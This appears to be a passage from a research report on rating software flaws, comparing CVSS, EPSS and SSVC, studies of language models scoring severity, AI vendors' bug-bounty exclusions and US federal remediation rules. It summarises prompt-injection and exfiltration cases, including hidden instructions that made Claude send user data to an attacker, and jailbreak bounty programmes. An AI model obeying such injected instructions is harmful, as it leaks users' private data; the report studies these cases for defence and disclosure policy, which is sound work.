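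Hellsten and colleagues compared scores for 113 flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers shut down in 2015. Even versions 2 and 3 of CVSS differed by 1.5 points on average and by as much as 5.7. EPSS correlated strongly with IronMiner, a commercial score that also draws on evidence of exploitation, but only moderately with CVSS. SSVC correlated weakly with all the other scores. Half of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which sells IronMiner, but the team doesn't name a best score, and the comparison can't show which ranking would have protected the network best.

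They also show how much a forecast depends on its time horizon. The median EPSS score in their data was 3% over 30 days. If the monthly risk stayed constant, the risk over a year would be about 35%. The yearly figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to leave a flaw in place.

One possible response is to combine the systems. Hellsten and colleagues suggest this formula:

Priority = CVSS × (SSVC ÷ 10) × (1 + EPSS)

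The formula counts SSVC's four labels, from least to most urgent, as 2, 5, 8 and 10. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8, the lowest label and an EPSS score of 3% gets a priority of 2.0, while one with a CVSS score of 6.5, the highest label and an EPSS score of 50% gets 9.8. The label matters most because it can cut the result to a fifth, while EPSS can at most double it. But 621 of the 659 records in the full dataset had the lowest label, so it wouldn't affect how most flaws rank against each other. The researchers call the formula a heuristic and have not validated it.

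None of this helps much with the mail assistant. EPSS and IronMiner score only flaws that have a CVE identifier, and a flaw in a company's internal tool usually won't have one.

### Ratings by language models

Vendors receive more reports than they can easily rate by hand, so there is a lot of interest in using language models instead. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave six models the public descriptions of over 31,000 CVEs and asked for the CVSS version 3.1 metrics. They withheld the CVE numbers because a model that sees the number may recall the published ratings.

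GPT-5 did best overall. The table compares its accuracy with that of always choosing the most common value.

| Metric | Most common value | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 84% | 85% |
| Attack vector | 73% | 88% |
| Privileges required | 50% | 72% |
| User interaction | 63% | 89% |
| Scope | 68% | 77% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 76% |
| Integrity | 37% | 78% |
| Availability | 40% | 68% |

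GPT-5 averages 79% accuracy per metric, but a severity score depends on all eight metrics. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight right only about 15% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the metrics are correlated.

The models tended to answer "network" when the attacker needed local access, and "none" when the attack required user interaction. Both errors were common, and both raise scores. The models also tended to rate scope as "unchanged", which lowers scores. They confused low privileges with none, and low confidentiality impact with high.

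Combining ratings from several models improves accuracy only slightly, because the models make the same mistakes. All six models got availability wrong on the same 28.7% of CVEs. When Jafarikhah and colleagues trained classifiers to combine the six answers, average accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 79.5%. They blame CVE descriptions that leave out essential details, although longer descriptions didn't produce better ratings.

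#### How a report's story misleads models

A full report has more detail than a CVE description, but it also includes the reporter's argument that the flaw is serious. Researchers who report flaws for money usually earn more for severe ones. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, which pays for reports about AI and machine-learning software. It compared the models' scores with the ratings that vendors and researchers had agreed on.

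With the best prompts, the models got the severity level right for 49.6% of reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering Medium. Fine-tuning raised this to 56.3%, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the training settings using the same reports. Depending on the model and prompt, 45% to 91% of scores were too high and 7% to 48% were too low. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low-severity reports.

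Feng and colleagues trace the inflation to three mistakes:

- The models treated possible harm as actual harm. One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files and mentioned that this might allow further attacks. The agreed rating for confidentiality was "none", but every model that gave a usable answer chose "high".
- They treated serious harm as a change of scope. In an example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. Scope is unchanged because Word and those files fall under the same authority, but all eight models answered "changed".
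- They treated missing information as the worst case. A high score needs only one plausible attack, whereas a low score needs grounds for ruling out worse ones, which reports rarely provide.

These explanations come from a close reading of only four reports, and the main test used older models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports. Unlike some of the older models, it made no arithmetic errors, but it could still inflate a score. In one case, a website let users change their email address without entering a password. Opus 5.5 scored this 6.1 on the grounds that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. When the researchers supplied a version that separated what the reporter claimed from what had been demonstrated, the score fell to 4.2.

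It is hard to say which score was right, because the NVD had rated the flaw 3.5 and Huntr had published 8.1. The two published ratings differed on three of these four reports, so some apparent model errors may be ordinary disagreement between people. A model can also learn one organisation's rating habits. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy could drop by 40% when they trained a model on one source's ratings and tested it on another's.

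Companies that don't want to send details of unpatched flaws to an outside service can run a small model themselves to rate severity, but the results so far are poor. In *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026) had such models score short pieces of vulnerable code. The model they recommend had a mean squared error of about 7, or a typical error of around 2.6 points.

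### Ratings of AI findings

No published study appears to have measured how closely people agree when they rate the severity of the same reported prompt injection or jailbreak. The 240 Huntr reports don't fill this gap, because cross-site scripting alone accounts for 69 of them, and Feng and colleagues say that no benchmark records how much independent assessors disagree about a single report.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Beyond the Mandate*. They catalogued 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments, rated them with OWASP's AIVSS, and then ran a study with eight raters to see whether independent experts would assign the same severity bands.

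The experts had an easier task than rating a real report, because the researchers had already defined the threats. They didn't have to work out from a stranger's email what had happened and how far it could go. Experts can also agree on the band while disagreeing about the factors behind it. Only eight of the 48 threats reached High in any version of the system, so raters could often agree just by staying in the lower bands.

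Severity ratings also depend on the scale used. Moia and colleagues rated 52 threats to language-model systems on both CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating, an older general method that is separate from AIVSS. The two methods gave different levels for 23 of the threats, and OWASP's was higher for 17 of these. Four threats had ratings two levels apart, such as Low and High. Six threats were rated Critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS.

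Part of the reason is that OWASP's method includes the attacker's motive and the chance of detection, which CVSS leaves out. The way it assigns levels also contributes. Raters score likelihood and impact from 0 to 9, sort each score into low, medium or high, and look up the combination in a table. A threat that scores 5.8 for both comes out Medium, while one that scores 6.5 for likelihood and 3.8 for impact comes out High, even though the product of its scores is smaller. The same team chose all the values, so the comparison shows how much the scales differ, but not how much raters would. Moia and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective.

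Flaws in AI assistants may well be harder to rate consistently than ordinary flaws, because their ratings so often depend on scope and user interaction. The changes to both metrics in CVSS version 4.0 may help, but the surveys and database comparisons above used earlier versions, so they can't show whether they do.

### Working with an unreliable score

A company should record the whole vector, with a sentence explaining each value, and use a calculator to produce the score. Anyone who later disagrees with the score can then find the exact value they dispute. The record should separate what the test demonstrated from what the reporter thinks could follow. It should also mark unknown facts as unknown, so that the team can check them instead of arguing about the rating. For the mail assistant, the team might write that the test leaked one employee's mail and that nobody has checked whether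 the assistant can reach shared mailboxes.

Two people should rate important findings separately and compare their vectors before discussing them. This shows which ratings are uncertain, though none of these studies tested whether it makes ratings more accurate. A language model could serve as an extra check, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that a rating is right because they make some of the same errors. Feng and colleagues recommend sending a finding to a person if the model rates it High or Critical based on a chain of further attacks, a change of scope or missing information.

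Written rules can settle recurring questions, such as whether the mailbox counts as part of the assistant. They stop similar findings from getting different scores just because different people rated them, though they don't make the answers correct. The company can test the rules by having staff re-rate a few old findings without seeing the original scores.

Deadlines should not depend on differences that raters can't reliably detect. On CVSS version 3.1, reasonable people could score the mail assistant's flaw anywhere from 7.5 (High) to 9.3 (Critical), as with EchoLeak. This disagreement doesn't matter if the company has one deadline for High and Critical findings, but if it allows 30 days for High and three for Critical, the deadline depends on who did the rating. The company could instead base the shorter deadline on facts it can check, such as whether an attacker has used the flaw, whether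 the attack works without a click and how many mailboxes it exposes.

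## Which reports do AI vendors decline to treat as vulnerabilities?

Before anyone rates a finding, the vendor decides whether it is a vulnerability. AI vendors nearly always accept reports that an attacker can access someone else's data. They often reject reports that a model produced something harmful or false, and they disagree with each other about prompt injection.

### What disclosure policies cover

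For *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods looked at 264 companies from the market analyst Gartner's lists of AI products. They searched for each company's disclosure policy, which tells researchers how to report flaws and which flaws the company wants to hear about. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies, and only 48 of the 168 policies they found mentioned AI flaws.

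The researchers split the AI passages in those 48 policies into 422 short units and labelled each by topic. Two of them separately labelled the same 100 units, with an agreement score of 0.816, where 1 is perfect. One researcher then labelled the rest. The researchers also counted how often the policies included or excluded each type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
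| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept flaws that they describe by the security rule broken, but more often reject those they describe by the model's output. Their most common reasons for excluding a flaw were that it had no demonstrable impact (eight cases) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). They also said that they couldn't reproduce such flaws consistently, that the risk was low, or that no patch was possible.

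The counts are small, and they describe written policies, not what vendors do with reports. Another 115 vendors accept reports but have policies that don't address AI. One of them, the code editor Cursor, has still patched a prompt injection flaw. Gartner's lists also leave out most small firms that build on someone else's model, as the mail assistant's owner does.

### The rules at four large vendors

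Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all pay outside researchers for reports through bug bounties. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, pays $250 to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer versions of Copilot. Prompt injection doesn't qualify if it has no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

Google opened a separate bug bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Google does pay, however, for attacks that change a victim's data or leak it without the victim's approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that Google counts a flaw as AI-related when interaction with a model is an integral part of it. A prompt injection that steals a victim's email should therefore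 qualify, because it leaks the victim's data.

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, but this programme also excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's policy dated 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from the company's main bounty and gives an email address for reporting them.

| | Microsoft (Copilot) | Google | OpenAI (safety bounty) | Anthropic (main bounty) |
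|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Not named, but the resulting content is excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Prompt injection that affects only the attacker | Excluded | Excluded | Not listed; the prompt injection rule requires a victim | Not mentioned |
| Harmful content | Excluded; reports go to the security portal, marked "AI derived harm" | Excluded; reports go through feedback tools in the product | Excluded unless it has a demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Excluded; reports go by email |
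| Model errors | Excluded if the model only pretends to run code; false content is also excluded | Not named separately | Not listed | Hallucinations excluded |

OpenAI's programme covers third-party prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time. This spares staff from investigating flukes but excludes some serious flaws. An emailed injection that works 40% of the time would not qualify, even though an attacker could improve the odds by sending several.

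The vendors do run separate programmes that pay for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of requests) that extracts detailed information about biological threats. In mid-2026, OpenAI doubled its top reward for a similar jailbreak to $50,000 and made its biology programme permanent, though private.

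Anthropic also invites reports of jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It rates them from 0 to 4 on the draft severity scale it published with Claude Fable 5. A jailbreak gets 0 if it adds nothing to the tools attackers already have. Anthropic may raise the level if no near-term mitigation exists, whereas some bounties exclude reports because there is no patch.

The mail assistant's flaw would probably be in scope if one of these vendors had built the assistant, because the flaw harms someone other than the attacker. But the company built the assistant itself, on a rented model, and the model's provider could decline the report for that reason. Microsoft, for example, excluded flaws in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation" from the bounty it ran for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026.

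### Three disputed reports

On 19 November 2025, the security firm Mindgard reported a flaw in Antigravity, Google's new AI programming tool. A malicious project could plant code that ran every time the tool started, even after the user reinstalled it. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), Google closed the report after 48 hours as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". In the accompanying message, Google gave a different reason, that it already knew about the problem and rewards only first reports.

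Google pointed to a public list of known issues in Antigravity. Mindgard replied that the list covered data leaks and commands run through prompt injection, while its finding involved a rules file that the tool was designed to obey. It also complained that, after closing the report, Google had broadened the list without telling Mindgard. After Mindgard published its account on 25 November, Google asked for more detail on the reopened report and filed a bug with the product team.

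Describing a reported flaw as both intended behaviour and a known issue is inconsistent, since a vendor has no reason to fix intended behaviour but may well be working on a known issue. Willison (2025) notes that Google listed the related flaws as ineligible for rewards but also said it was working to fix them.

Anthropic changed its position faster in a case from the previous month. Security researcher Johann Rehberger found that hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's private data to an attacker's account. According to SecurityWeek, Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October, and the company closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. Anthropic's documentation already warned about leaks of this kind and recommended precautions.

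Rehberger then published the attack. *Claude Pirate* (2025), on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports that Anthropic confirmed on 30 October that such flaws were in scope and blamed an error in its process. Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) describes a similar leak that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated in January 2026 in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. Anthropic had not fixed the method Rehberger reported, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

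The largest of the three disputes concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. One of its interfaces starts programs on the computer where it runs. OX Security, a security firm, found that products built on MCP could let an attacker choose what to run. The firm contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical commentary. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol.

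According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, Anthropic considers the interface secure by default and holds developers responsible for checking what they pass to it. This division of responsibility is reasonable because the interface is meant to start programs. OX Security answers that Anthropic could restrict the permitted commands once, in its own software kits, and protect every product that uses them. It says the design led to more than ten CVEs rated High or Critical in other companies' products. One maker, Flowise, filtered its inputs, but flyingpenguin says the filter failed.

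A behaviour can be "by design" in one product and a vulnerability in another that depends on the first. The OX Security findings got identifiers and fixes only where a downstream company took responsibility for them.

### Is an exclusion an unrecorded risk acceptance?

A vendor that knows about a weakness but declines to treat reports of it as vulnerabilities can appear to be accepting the risk without formally recording that decision, while its customers remain exposed. GitHub comes close to calling this risk acceptance in a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, which accepts the low risk of some AI flaws as a trade-off between security and usability. But a bounty policy usually doesn't state who made the decision or when they will review it, as a proper acceptance record would.

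One good reply from vendors is that a bounty's scope only determines what they pay for, so they may still fix problems outside it. Anthropic says in its May 2026 policy that it will probably close as duplicates new reports of ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool, because it is already working on a broader fix.

The other reply is that harmful content can't be divided into separate bugs. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI issues until October 2025, distinguished vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with a useful feature and need safeguards against misuse at scale. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* added that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, that it is hard to tell whether two are duplicates, and that there may be infinitely many.

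On this view, content reports belong with safety teams, who can look for patterns in many conversations and retrain the model. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that feedback tools in Google's products record details those teams need, such as the model version and the user's context. Piao and colleagues offer a comparison that supports the vendors: a spell-checker will correct the spelling in an abusive letter, and nobody could report that as a bug.

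This is convincing for an offensive poem, because the vendor learns little from another example and more from how often the model writes such things across thousands of requests. But outsiders can't check whether anyone is tracking that rate. Neither Google, in its announcement, nor the other three companies, in their bounty rules, promises to publish the rate or names a level at which it would act. Piao and colleagues recommend a procedure for stopping users or switching off features when abuse becomes intolerable, with enough data sharing for outside researchers to help set the threshold. If a vendor published its rate and threshold and named the person responsible, its exclusion would be much closer to a recorded acceptance of the risk.

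The problems vendors exclude are also common. Among about 320 public incidents involving the vendors in the study, discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% and misinformation for 15%. The incident database relies on news reports and public submissions, so it probably overrepresents visible failures compared with security flaws that companies fix quietly.

The safety-team reply doesn't apply to the three disputes, because they concerned stolen files and unwanted programs, not offensive text. In Rehberger's case, the vendor mistakenly classed the report as a safety matter. Vendors could avoid this mistake by sorting reports by what happens to the victim, regardless of the attacker's technique.

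Some exclusions pass the decision to the customer instead. In one mode, Claude Code edits files without asking, and other software on the same computer may run those files. Anthropic says the user who turns the mode on is responsible for the result. That is fair only if the user understands the risk. The mail assistant's owner should therefore read its provider's exclusions and lists of known issues, and enter any that apply in its own risk records. The provider's decision not to treat something as a vulnerability doesn't mean anyone at the company has accepted the risk.

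### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher and the affected companies agree on an embargo, is well established for ordinary software. It works less smoothly when a flaw affects several vendors' models and some of the vendors don't consider it a flaw. Piao and colleagues describe an early attempt by Boucher and Anderson, who reported that a hidden change to text encoding could mislead commercial language systems. They received little response, and most of the providers had not introduced fixes at the time.

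In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a disclosure process that would also cover problems such as bias and misuse. In 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers, and a way to relay reports to everyone in the supply chain. The FLARE-AI form followed in 2026.

Legal protection has spread furthest. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of policies that mention AI include a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, compared with 18% of other policies. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also both added OWASP's list of top risks for language-model applications to their reporting categories. A researcher can now file an AI finding with a vendor whose policy never mentions AI, but still can't tell in advance whether the vendor will accept it.

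There is less evidence of a common report format. Microsoft asks for the conversation identifier and Anthropic for a working demonstration, while OpenAI applies its 50% threshold to prompt injection. None of the three mentions a shared format in its bounty rules. OpenAI's safety and security teams forward reports to each other when the wrong team receives them, which could prevent a mistake like the one in Rehberger's case, but only within OpenAI.

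Confidentiality terms can also make it harder for researchers to pass a report on to other vendors. Anthropic's main bounty lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. Its programme for universal jailbreaks requires a non-disclosure agreement that forbids participants from revealing a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has resolved it. This keeps dangerous techniques out of circulation, but a participant who suspects the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model needs Anthropic's permission before warning the competitor.

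## How do US federal rules turn a rating into a deadline, a report or an accepted flaw?

Severity alone is a poor guide to what to fix first, because attackers never use most vulnerabilities. In 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, a November 2026 article on the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 of those 100,000.

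Suppose half of the 100,000 flaws were rated High or Critical, and that half included every flaw attackers used. A company that fixed all 50,000 would stop every attack on these flaws, but 97% of its repairs would go to flaws that nobody was exploiting. A flaw also gets the same CVSS base score on a public web server as on a test machine that no outsider can reach.

Two sets of US federal rules from June 2026 base deadlines on exposure and the likelihood of exploitation as well as on impact. One binds government agencies, and the other binds companies that sell them cloud services.

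### EPSS, SSVC and the KEV catalogue

FIRST updates its EPSS forecasts of exploitation every day, using a machine-learning model trained on records of past attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a CVE to its KEV catalogue after finding reliable evidence that attackers have used the flaw.

The catalogue and EPSS complement each other because the catalogue helps only after attackers have exploited a flaw, while EPSS can give a warning beforehand, though often a weak one.

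SSVC turns such facts into a decision about how soon to act. In CISA's version, the decision is Track, Track*, Attend or Act. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

CISA created the KEV catalogue in 2021 through a directive that set deadlines for agencies to fix the flaws in it. The NVD, which lists every CVE, then had just over 160,000 entries, according to the questions and answers in CISA's *BOD 22-01*. New entries in the first ten and a half months of 2026 came to more than 60% of that number.

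### The June 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026, CISA merged the 2021 directive and an older one about internet-facing systems into Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Civilian agencies in the executive branch must follow *BOD 26-04* (2026), but it does not cover national security systems or certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies.

For each vulnerability, the agency needs the answers to four questions:

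1. Is the vulnerable asset publicly exposed?
2. Is the CVE in the KEV catalogue?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Does the attacker gain total control of the asset, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so each agency has to answer only the first itself. Automation and technical impact are also standard SSVC questions, but the CVSS score is not one of the four factors.

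The four questions have two possible answers each, which makes 16 combinations. *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal*, by Synack, a company that sells security testing, sorts them into five tiers.

| Deadline | What leads to it |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus forensic triage | The flaw is in the KEV catalogue and gives total control |
| 3 days | Other highest-risk combinations, such as an exposed asset, an automatable attack and total control, even if the flaw isn't in the catalogue yet |
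| 14 days | Most combinations in which the flaw is in the catalogue |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations |
| Next upgrade | None of the risk criteria apply |

Forensic triage means checking whether an attacker got in before the agency applied the patch, because patching doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

A deadline can also shorten from months to days if the agency connects an internal server to the internet or CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue, because either event changes the answers that set the deadline. Synack concludes that agencies need to know at all times which of their systems are exposed.

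The bottom tier is unusual because it officially allows agencies to leave flaws unfixed. CISA (2026) says the aim is to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer action on lower-risk ones. Some lower-risk flaws can wait until a system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

The directive doesn't apply to contractors, but the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that agencies must review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA's acting director also encouraged other organisations to adopt similar policies.

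It is too early to tell how well agencies will comply, because they had until 7 August 2026 to update their policies and have until 7 December to start working to the new deadlines. Under the 2021 directive, agencies had to report their progress, but those that missed deadlines faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Cloud companies have more to lose, because the government can withdraw the certification they need to sell to agencies.

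### FedRAMP's rules for cloud services

That certification comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration. FedRAMP has four certification classes, from A (the least assurance) to D (the most). Class C is closest to the level FedRAMP used to call Moderate. Perplexity, an AI company, was the first to get Class C certification through FedRAMP's full new, faster process, according to Will (2026) in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

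FedRAMP had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027. After CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved the date up to 7 December 2026 for new and existing certifications. Until 7 March 2027, a provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, and all agencies will receive notice of the plan. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

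"Provider" here means the company that sells the cloud service. In AI law, the word means the developer of the AI system, which may be a different company.

FedRAMP uses capitalized keywords to show how binding each rule is. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), MUST marks an absolute requirement, and a provider that fails to meet it may face corrective action or lose its certification. SHOULD allows exceptions, but the provider has to weigh the consequences carefully and document its decision. MAY marks an option. The main rules for a Class C service use these keywords as follows.

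| What the provider does | Force |
|---|---|
| Evaluate each flaw's exploitability, internet-reachability and impact on agencies | MUST |
| Assume that attackers can automate the attack, unless evidence proves otherwise | MUST |
| Finish the evaluation within 5 days of detecting the flaw | SHOULD |
| Lower the flaw's impact rating by the deadline | SHOULD |
| Remediate flaws in the KEV catalogue by CISA's due dates | SHOULD |
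| Treat the most dangerous flaws as reportable incidents | SHOULD |
| Report a reportable incident on time | MUST |
| Report on vulnerabilities at least monthly | MUST |
| Label a flaw as accepted if the provider won't fully mitigate or remediate it within 192 days | MUST |

The rules are stricter about reporting flaws than about repairing them. A provider can miss a repair deadline and still comply if it documents a good reason, but it must include the flaw in its reports.

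### How providers rate a flaw

Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), the provider makes three judgements about each flaw.

The provider decides whether the flaw is **likely exploitable**. FedRAMP (2026) defines a flaw as likely exploitable if the provider has not fully mitigated it, a likely attacker can reach it, and an attacker who knew about it would probably do harm. "Likely" means a reasonable degree of probability in context, so there is no numerical threshold. At a minimum, a flaw counts if an automated system can exploit it over the internet without logging in. FedRAMP expects most flaws that scanners find not to meet these conditions, but warns that providers who recklessly dismiss flaws put their certification at risk.

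It decides whether the flaw is **internet-reachable**, meaning that something sent from the public internet could trigger it. A flaw can qualify even if the vulnerable machine has no internet connection of its own. In an SQL injection, for example, text that a visitor enters on a website can reach a database on a private network.

This test suits AI assistants better than the directive's question about public exposure. An assistant that runs behind a firewall might not count as a publicly exposed asset, but it is internet-reachable if it reads email from strangers.

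A provider can stop a flaw from being internet-reachable by filtering out the dangerous input before it arrives. For an ordinary flaw, this works if the filter can recognise every harmful input. A filter that catches 99% of prompt injections still leaves the flaw internet-reachable, because a message from the internet could trigger it. The provider could instead prevent this by keeping all outside mail away from the assistant.

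Finally, the provider estimates the harm to agencies and gives the flaw a **Potential Agency Impact N-rating** (PAIN). The scale originally ran from N1 to N5. FedRAMP added N0 on 5 October 2026 to make clear that a provider can remove the impact entirely.

| Rating | Expected effect of an attack |
|---|---|
| N0 | Extremely unlikely to harm any agency |
| N1 | Minimal: only some users would notice, for example because the service is slower |
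| N2 | Narrow: some users lose the service for less than 12 hours, or the attack compromises an extremely limited amount and type of data |
| N3 | Disruptive for one agency: many users lose the service for less than 24 hours, or the attack compromises large amounts or many types of data |
| N4 | Disruptive for more than one agency, or debilitating for one |
| N5 | Debilitating for more than one agency: most users lose the service, or the attack compromises most of the data |

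If the provider doesn't know what the effect would be, it must treat it as debilitating until it can prove otherwise. Feng and colleagues criticised language models for rating reports on the same assumption. The assumption makes more sense here, because the rating sets a deadline for action and the provider can lower the rating as soon as it has evidence.

The scale has gaps. A leak of two hundred emails is more than "extremely limited" but may not be a "large amount", so two providers could reasonably give it different ratings. When a flaw affects several agencies equally, N3 doesn't apply because it covers disruption at only one agency, so the rating jumps from N2 to N4.

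### The deadlines

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets these deadlines for Class C, counted from the evaluation:

| Rating | Likely exploitable and internet-reachable | Likely exploitable, not internet-reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

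Flaws rated below N2 have no deadline, and providers deal with them during routine work as they see fit. For flaws in the first column, Classes A and B allow twice as long as Class C. Class D allows half as long as Class C, except at N5, where the deadline is 12 hours.

The judgement about exploitability can affect the deadline more than the impact rating does. An internet-reachable flaw rated N4 has a deadline of four days if it is likely exploitable and 64 days if it isn't.

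To meet a deadline, the provider only has to lower the flaw's rating, either by remediating the flaw or by mitigating it. FedRAMP considers a flaw *partially mitigated* if its likelihood or impact has been reduced but some risk of exploitation remains. It considers a flaw *fully mitigated* if its likelihood or impact is negligible, even though the flaw still exists.

Flaws in the KEV catalogue are an exception, because FedRAMP expects providers to remediate them by CISA's due dates even after fully mitigating them. The rule is only a SHOULD, and FedRAMP says valid technical reasons can justify not following it.

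Some companies say they lack the resources to deal with exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded that companies that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly shouldn't be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out many AI assistants, because nobody can quickly fix a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads. The written rule is more lenient, since a provider can usually lower the rating within days by restricting or switching off a feature, though customers may object.

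### When a flaw counts as a reportable incident

A FedRAMP reportable incident is one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of agencies' data. FedRAMP also expects Class C providers to treat a flaw as a reportable incident, even before any attack, if it is likely exploitable, internet-reachable and rated N4 or N5. The flaw stops counting as an incident once the provider has mitigated it to N3 or below. If an N5 flaw is likely exploitable but not internet-reachable, a Class C provider may choose whether to treat it as an incident.

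FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* gives Class C providers these deadlines:

| Rating | First report | Updates | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 to N5 | 1 hour | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| N2 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 business day |
| N1 | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 business day |

The first deadline is counted from when the provider identifies the incident as reportable, and the last is counted from when it has resolved the incident and recovered. If the provider doesn't promptly rate the incident, it must use the deadlines for N5. The provider sends the report to FedRAMP and the affected agencies. The report describes the incident and its timeline, the rating, the effect on agencies' data, the recovery plan and the agencies likely to be affected. The provider can't know all of this within an hour, so it sends what it has and adds the rest later.

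For some services, these reporting rules start later than the vulnerability rules. Services certified under Rev5, FedRAMP's older, document-based process, must follow the reporting rules from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until 1 June. Services already certified under the newer process, 20x, have the same start date, but their grace period lasts until their first independent assessment that starts after that date. New 20x applicants have had to comply since 4 July 2026. So in December 2026, an existing provider may have a flaw that it should treat as a reportable incident, even though the new one-hour deadline does not yet apply to it.

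The threshold also gives providers a reason to rate flaws leniently. A provider that rates a reachable, exploitable flaw N4 has an hour to tell its government customers about it, but one that rates it N3 can wait for the monthly report. FedRAMP leaves this rating to the provider, and human raters often disagree about much simpler questions.

### Accepted after 192 days

A flaw becomes an accepted vulnerability when the provider decides not to fully mitigate or remediate it, or when the provider has not done so, or will not do so, within 192 days of the evaluation. Until then, a flaw that is past its deadline but that the provider still intends to fix is *overdue*.

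The second way prevents providers from promising a fix indefinitely. Under the old rules, providers kept plans of action and milestones, which listed weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. Providers mostly used these plans to accept weaknesses for long periods, so FedRAMP replaced the plans with a list of accepted weaknesses.

For each accepted vulnerability, FedRAMP requires the provider to report eight things:

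1. its tracking number
2. when and how the provider detected the flaw
3. when the provider finished evaluating it
4. whether it is internet-reachable
5. whether it is likely exploitable
6. its current N-rating
7. why the provider has accepted it
8. anything else that would help agencies assess or reduce the risk.

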